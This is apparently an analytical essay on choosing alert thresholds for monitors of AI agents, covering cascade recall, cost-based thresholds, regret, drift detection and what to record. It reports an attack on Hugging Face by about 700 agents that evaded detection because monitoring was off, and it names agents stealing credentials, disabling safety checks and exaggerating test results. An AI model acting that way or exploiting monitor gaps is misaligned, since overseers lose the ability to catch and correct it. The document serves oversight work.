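Replaying old incidents through a cascade shows which layer misses them. Suppose an operator has 50 recorded incidents, the probe passes 48 of them, the model reviewer passes 41 of those, and the investigating agent passes 40. Overall recall is 80%, and seven of the ten misses occur at the model reviewer. Lowering the probe's threshold would recover at most two, so the operator should first look at the reviewer's threshold and instructions.

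A poor result on recorded incidents is strong evidence against a monitor, because these incidents are usually the easiest to notice, and a monitor that misses many of them will probably do no better on the rest. A good result is much weaker evidence in the monitor's favour, particularly if an earlier version of the same cascade found the incidents, because the record then omits whatever that version missed.

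The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was discovered without the monitor. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled some safeguards during the evaluation so that the results would reflect what its models could do. The report concludes that OpenAI's production guardrails would have identified the activity as unsafe. Henry quotes the report's claim that the current monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

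That claim is plausible, but detecting such a large incident is easier than detecting a single misbehaving agent. If a monitor had only a 1% chance of flagging each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, and its errors were independent, the chance of it flagging at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.9%. Most of the agents were copies of the same model, so the errors would be correlated and the real probability would be lower. One early alert could still have been enough to stop the attack. But success on this incident would be weak evidence that the monitor would catch an agent working alone.

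The incident also adds a term to the formula for a cascade's recall:

recall of the whole system = coverage × r₁ × r₂ × …

Coverage is the share of misbehaviour that happens where the monitor is running. For this attack it was zero, so no threshold could have caught it. The share of ordinary traffic monitored is a poor substitute. A monitor may read 99.9% of sessions and still miss the worst incident of the year if it happens in a test environment where someone has switched the monitor off.

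### Severity tiers

The operator in the example deployment could log every session above threshold A, send those above B to reviewers, and pause the agent above C. Each week it would log 10,089 sessions, have people read 1,070 of them, and pause the agent in about 140, of which 100 would be harmless. If investigators later discover an incident, they can look back through the log for weak signals.

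These tiers depend only on how suspicious a session looks. An operator also has to consider how bad the suspected behaviour would be, since a 5% chance that an agent has stolen credentials may deserve attention sooner than an 80% chance that it has exaggerated its test results. If the monitor labels the type of suspected behaviour and gives a reasonably accurate probability, the operator can set a separate threshold for each type. The figures below are invented.

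| Suspected behaviour | Log at | Human review at | Pause the agent at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated test results | 20% | 80% | Never |
| Disabled a safety check | 5% | 30% | 90% |
| Stole credentials | 1% | 5% | 50% |

Severe behaviour has the lowest threshold in every column. But for every kind of behaviour, pausing requires more evidence than logging, because a mistaken pause interrupts legitimate work however serious the suspicion was.

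With tiers, a monitor can also flag a severe case but rate it too low. Suppose it flags 45 of 50 severe incidents but puts 15 of them in the moderate tier. Its recall is 90%, but only 30 of the 50 trigger the urgent response, so recall for that response is 60%. Operators should report both figures. OpenAI's count of zero top-level alerts could in principle reflect this kind of error, although people also reviewed the moderate alerts and could have corrected it.

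A layer can block an action only if it is fast enough to review the action first. A probe can score an agent's work in real time, but an investigation may take minutes or hours. The monitor OpenAI described in March reviewed sessions afterwards, and the company said a faster version might eventually check actions before agents took them. Until the slower layers can keep up, an operator that wants to prevent damage has to let a fast monitor pause the agent without waiting for them. The slower layers can then decide whether the agent may continue, so a false alarm delays the task instead of ending it.

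## Choosing a threshold when costs and error rates are uncertain

Every layer of a cascade needs a threshold, and operators have four main rules for choosing one. They can fix the false positive rate, send reviewers as many of the highest-scoring sessions as they have time to read, guarantee a minimum recall, or minimise the combined cost of reviews and misses. The table applies each rule to the example deployment and then to the same deployment with ten times as much misbehaviour. The recall figures in the second row are interpolated between thresholds B and C.

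| Rule | 100 misbehaving sessions a week | 1,000 misbehaving sessions a week |
|---|---|---|
| Flag at most 0.1% of harmless sessions | B: 1,070 alerts, 70% recall | B: 1,699 alerts, 70% recall |
| Review the 1,000 highest scores | Just above B: 68% recall | Between B and C: 53% recall |
| Catch at least 90% of misbehaviour | A: 10,089 alerts | A: 10,890 alerts |
| Minimise cost, if a miss costs as much as 100 reviews | B: 1,070 alerts | A: 10,890 alerts |

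A fixed false positive rate is the easiest threshold rule to defend, because the operator can set it from harmless sessions alone and it doesn't depend on the base rate. But the rule gives no way to decide whether 0.1% is the right rate or whether 30 misses a week are tolerable.

Setting the threshold so that alerts fill the review capacity ensures that somebody reads every alert. But the threshold then rises as misbehaviour becomes more common, so recall falls when the operator needs it most. In a week with no misbehaviour, reviewers would still get 1,000 alerts. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes decisions with a fixed quota, such as allocating intensive-care beds, from decisions that can be made one at a time. Alert review has a fixed quota only while the operator can't hire more reviewers.

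Setting a minimum recall makes sense when misbehaviour is so serious that the operator would accept almost any number of false alerts to catch it. This requires confirmed cases of misbehaviour, which are scarce. Minimising cost requires even more information: error rates, a base rate and a cost for each miss. It is still the best starting point because it is the only rule that weighs misses against reviews. An operator who prefers another rule can also use it to work out the cost per miss that their threshold implies.

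### The cost rule

Suppose a review costs C, whether or not the alert is real, and missing a case of misbehaviour costs L. If a session has probability p of being misbehaviour, leaving it unread costs pL on average. The operator should therefore raise an alert when

p > C / L

If a review takes 15 minutes and a miss does as much harm as losing 25 hours of reviewers' time, then L, the harm from a miss measured in reviews, is 100, and the operator should review anything with more than a 1% chance of being misbehaviour. L should include only the harm that a review would prevent, so if reviewers recognise 80% of the real cases they read, L falls to 80 and the threshold rises to 1.25%.

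The costs of false alerts and missed misbehaviour need to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found a mistake in the costs supplied with a well-known dataset of German loan applications. They were 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank keeps its money either way. An operator who counts the time spent reviewing false alerts but not real ones makes the same kind of error.

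The rule also needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 1% of the sessions given a probability of 1% really are misbehaviour. Few monitors give these, partly because their training data contain far more misbehaviour than live traffic. If only the base rate differs, changing from b in training to b′ in use, Elkan's correction can be written as

new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

A monitor trained on equal numbers of harmless and misbehaving sessions may give a session a 99% probability of misbehaviour. In the example deployment, the corrected probability is just under 1%.

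The harm from a miss is harder to estimate, and *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical prediction, calls the balance between the two kinds of error typically subjective. One way to estimate this balance is to ask the operator how many sessions, at most, they would have people read to find one real case. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer, which means a threshold of 10%.

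Operators can also run the calculation in reverse to check a threshold they have already chosen. The invented severity tiers for the example deployment sent suspected credential theft to a reviewer at a probability of 5%. That implies that missing a theft is only as bad as spending five hours on 20 reviews. Most operators would consider a missed theft much worse than that, so the threshold should be lower.

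### The example with a price on each miss

If each alert gets one review costing 1 unit and each miss costs L units, the weekly cost of a threshold is the number of alerts plus L times the number of misses. Moving from threshold C to B adds 930 reviews and catches 30 more cases, so it lowers the total cost only if a miss costs more than 31 units. Moving from B to A adds 9,019 reviews and catches 20 more cases, so it lowers the total cost only if a miss costs more than about 451 units.

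| Misbehaving sessions per week | C is cheapest | B is cheapest | A is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Below 301 | 301 to 4,501 | Above 4,501 |
| 100 | Below 31 | 31 to 451 | Above 451 |
| 1,000 | Below 4 | 4 to 46 | Above 46 |

If each review takes 15 minutes and there are 100 misbehaving sessions, B is the best of the three when a miss is as bad as losing between about 8 and 113 hours of reviewers' time. With 10 misbehaving sessions, the range is about 75 to 1,125 hours. Even C isn't worth its reviews when a miss does very little harm, which with 100 misbehaving sessions means less than 3.5 units.

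A threshold's average precision can be misleading because it includes alerts that a stricter threshold would also raise. One alert in 112 is real at A, so if an operator thinks a miss is as bad as 200 reviews, A is better than having no monitor (a total cost of 12,089 units against 20,000). But only one in 451 of the alerts that A adds to B is real, so B is the better choice, with a total cost of 7,070 units.

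### Costs hidden in summary scores

Choosing the threshold with the best F-score seems to avoid putting a price on misses, but it only hides the price. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, prove that maximising the Fβ score is the same as minimising a total cost in which

cost of a miss = 1 + β² − F\*

cost of a false alert = F\*

where F\* is the best score achievable. Nghiem and colleagues compared definitions of a dangerous model using F0.5, and their monitor scored about 0.93. At that score a false alert counts as about three times as bad as a miss, and few people would deliberately choose that ratio for a monitor of dangerous models.

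The relative weight that an F-score implicitly gives to misses and false alerts also changes with the monitor's performance. Of the three thresholds in the example deployment, C has the highest F0.5, which is 0.30. At that score the ratio is reversed, and a miss counts as about three times as bad as a false alert. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) show the same dependence for F1 in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. With calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 score, so a worse monitor gets a lower threshold, and a monitor with no information maximises F1 by flagging everything.

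Plain accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences. FINRA's thresholding guide instead weights the errors explicitly, at 20 to 1, and that ratio would favour C in the example deployment.

### Choosing with ranges instead of single figures

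An operator who can't name one price can compare thresholds over a range. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis for this purpose in 2006. It plots each option's net benefit against the threshold probability t, which is the cost rule's C / L:

net benefit = recall × base rate − false positive rate × (1 − base rate) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor converts false alerts into an equivalent number of real cases. At a threshold probability of 10%, nine false alerts cancel out one real case. The table gives the net benefit per million sessions in the example deployment.

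| | t = 10% | t = 1% | t = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1,021 | −11 | 80 |
| B | −41 | 60 | 69 |
| C | 29 | 39 | 40 |
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 1%, B is as valuable as a monitor that finds 60 cases a week with no false alerts, while A is worse than having no monitor. B is the highest of the three from about 0.2% to 3.2%. If every percentage the operator considers reasonable falls in that range, they can choose B without settling on one. Vickers and colleagues plot their example only up to 20%, because they think no patient or doctor could reasonably demand a higher risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy.

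A net benefit curve assumes one base rate. When the base rate is uncertain too, the operator can calculate each threshold's regret, which is its cost minus the cost of the best threshold in the same circumstances. For example, the operator might estimate that there are between 10 and 100 misbehaving sessions a week and that a miss costs the same as 50 to 500 reviews.

| Misbehaving sessions | Cost of a miss | Regret at A | Regret at B | Regret at C |
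|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 9,655 | 753 | 0 |
| 10 | 500 | 8,002 | 0 | 597 |
| 100 | 50 | 8,019 | 0 | 570 |
| 100 | 500 | 0 | 981 | 15,051 |

B has the smallest worst-case regret. It is the best choice in only two of the four rows, but in the other two its regret is at most 981 reviews a week. Checking the four extreme combinations is enough, because with fixed error rates the regret can't be larger anywhere between them.

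The result depends on the ranges. If the operator thinks there could be 1,000 misbehaving sessions, B's worst-case regret rises to about 91,000 and A becomes the safest choice. An extreme case can therefore decide the outcome even if nobody thinks it likely. Flores and colleagues instead average regret over the plausible range of costs, which reduces the influence of extreme cases but requires the operator to decide how much weight to give each cost.

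The number of available reviews may determine the choice anyway. An operator with 1,000 reviews a week can't use A, which needs about 10,000. B is also slightly over the limit, but raising its threshold enough to drop the 70 lowest-scoring alerts should lose only one or two real cases. If A would cost much less than B under estimates the operator believes, the operator has a reason to hire more reviewers.

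### When more labels are worth more than a better threshold

Uncertainty about the error rates doesn't stop an operator from choosing the option with the best expected result today. It does affect whether to collect more labels first. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*, measure the value of new data by how much it should improve the decision. The upper limit is the value of knowing the truth:

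value of perfect information = average of the best net benefit in each case − best average net benefit

Suppose the operator uses threshold B but could hire enough reviewers for A. About 9,000 sessions a week score between the two. The operator thinks either 5 or 60 of these involve misbehaviour, with equal probability, and counts one miss as equivalent to 200 reviews. Moving to A would lose the equivalent of 8,000 reviews a week if there are 5 and gain 3,000 if there are 60. The average is a loss of 2,500, so the operator should stay at B for now. Knowing which number is right would be worth 1,500 reviews a week, because half the time the operator would move to A and gain 3,000.

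Suppose reviewers first read a random 900 of those sessions. They would find about 6 cases if the total is 60, and usually none or one if it is 5. Moving to A only if they find at least three would save about 1,390 units a week on average, so the savings would cover the audit within a week. An audit of 90 sessions, a tenth of the size, would save about 480 units a week, which is more than a third as much.

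Sadatsafavi and colleagues found similar diminishing returns for a model that predicts death after a heart attack. Data on 1,000 more patients would bring a benefit equivalent to correctly identifying 806 more patients a year across the United States, but beyond about 4,000 patients, more data would add little.

Labels don't help with this decision if every plausible answer leads to the same threshold. For example, if a miss is as bad as 100 reviews, B is better than A whether the band contains 5 cases or 60, and if a miss is as bad as 2,000 reviews, A is better either way. The audit also doesn't help with this choice if the operator can't hire the extra reviewers, though its result might persuade someone to pay for them.

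### Whether acting on an alert helps

So far a false alert has cost only a reviewer's time. An automatic response can also spoil legitimate work, and may do little good even when the alert is real. If acting on a real alert gains g and acting on a false one loses h, then acting helps on average only when

precision > h / (g + h)

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) measured both quantities for four small language models solving maths problems. Theron stopped each solution partway, either at its first error or at a similar point in a correct solution, and inserted a note giving the model's confidence as 10%, or as 95% in the comparison runs. The table shows the results when the model was also told to recheck its work if its confidence fell below 50%.

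| Model | Gain on wrong solutions (points) | Loss on correct solutions (points) | Minimum precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |

The models differ in how well they repair mistakes and how easily doubt makes them abandon correct work. Mistral rarely fixed an error, so most flags would have to be right to make up for the correct work lost. Llama repaired about as many errors as Qwen but lost four times as much correct work. The figure for Phi-4 is the least certain, because it comes from few problems and the measured loss could be due to chance. These are maths errors in models much weaker than current agents, so the percentages don't carry over to misbehaviour. The method still applies, but an operator should measure g and h again for each agent and each response.

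Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show how much a monitor's effect depends on the response to its alerts, even when its accuracy is fixed. In their example, half of all attempts would succeed if left alone, and a monitor correctly classifies 90% of failing attempts and 90% of succeeding ones. Each alert restarts the task. The monitor lowers the overall success rate by 5 percentage points if fresh attempts never succeed, but raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time.

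Even a low false positive rate can be too high. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that stop a simulated robot arm and restart its task when it seems to be failing. About 14% of attempts failed. One monitor caught 88% of the failures, but on average 60% of the time limit had passed by then, so stopping saved little. The monitor would have been worth using only with a false positive rate below 1.01%. The researchers had aimed for 5%, and the rate on new attempts was 7.25%, so using the monitor was worse than never intervening.

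They also tried choosing thresholds by cost. In five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the lowest-cost threshold on the tuning data raised no alerts on the test data. A gentler response, in which the arm released and retracted instead of restarting, cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. If blocks disrupt too much work, changing what an alert triggers may therefore help an operator more than moving the threshold.

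### When to reset a threshold

A new model can change the base rate, recall and false positive rate at once. Jain and Vedam found that restarting a coding agent after 16 steps raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by about 2 percentage points on seven tasks, a gain that came from a single failed attempt. The same rule lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate by 42 points on those tasks.

New traffic mainly changes the false positive rate. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set one monitor to a 5% false positive rate, but it flagged 26.5% of successful attempts on tasks it had not encountered. Redefining misbehaviour doesn't change the scores, but it changes which ones count as errors, so the operator has to relabel the old cases before comparing thresholds. If the monitor or its instructions change, old and new scores are no longer comparable, since an 8 from one version may correspond to a 6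 from the other. The operator can compare the two versions by running both on the same traffic for a while before switching.

The example deployment collects 100,000 sessions in about 17 hours, so the operator can restore the intended false positive rate within a day of any change. Remeasuring recall takes much longer. Automatically adjusting the threshold to keep the number of alerts constant is risky. If a new model misbehaves ten times as often, the adjustment raises the threshold and hides most of the increase. Reviewers should examine a sample of the extra alerts before anyone raises the threshold.

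Operators often watch for gradual changes with drift detectors, which compare recent data with a reference sample and raise an alarm when the two differ. Repeated checks produce more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it runs has a 93% chance of at least one in a year, and ten such tests would produce about 26 a year.

In the ICLR workshop paper *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five detectors once a day for 30 simulated days on data that never changed. The population stability index, which compares histograms and is widely used in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records. With 200 records it raised one on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 on none. The other four did better on small batches, but a low false-alarm rate doesn't prove that a detector is good. One of the four, maximum mean discrepancy, raised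 almost no false alarms but also missed every change that Singh introduced later.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. If that chance is 5% and there are 52 weekly checks, each check gets about 0.1%. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms but also led to more missed changes. The paper's tables don't support the first claim, because they give identical false-alarm counts with and without the correction at every batch size, though the arithmetic behind the correction is still sound.

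Ordinary week-to-week variation gives a rough guide to which changes to ignore. If alerts are independent, B's weekly total will be within about 64 of 1,070 in 95% of weeks, and the number of real cases within about 16 of 70. A week with 90 confirmed cases is therefore worth investigating, but one with 80 probably isn't. Clusters of similar sessions make the variation larger.

### What to record

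A threshold is easier to check if the operator writes down the reasons before seeing how it performs. For B, the record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Version of the written rules, and who decides disputed cases |
| Monitor | Model, version and full instructions |
| Unit and response | Whole sessions; each alert gets a 15-minute human review |
| Harmless data | Number of sessions, dates, how they were chosen and cleaned |
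| Confirmed cases | Number, source and kind, including how many were staged |
| Error rates | False positive rate and recall, with intervals and raw counts |
| Reviewers | Measured recall and rate of false confirmations |
| Assumptions | 10 to 100 misbehaving sessions a week; a miss costs 50 to 500 reviews |
| Rule | Smallest worst-case regret: 981 at B, 9,655 at A, 15,051 at C |
| Limit | 1,000 reviews a week, so B needs a slightly higher threshold |
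| Reset | After a new model, monitor, definition or kind of traffic; otherwise every three months |

The raw counts should cover several thresholds, including ones the operator rejected. A critic who thinks avoiding one miss justifies 5,000 reviews could then recalculate the choice without seeing any transcripts. The record should also include how many thresholds, monitors and sets of instructions the operator tried, because the best of 20 attempts on the same few cases will look better than it is. If the limit on reviews forced a higher threshold than the cost rule would give, the operator should record both thresholds and an estimate of how many more cases the higher one misses.
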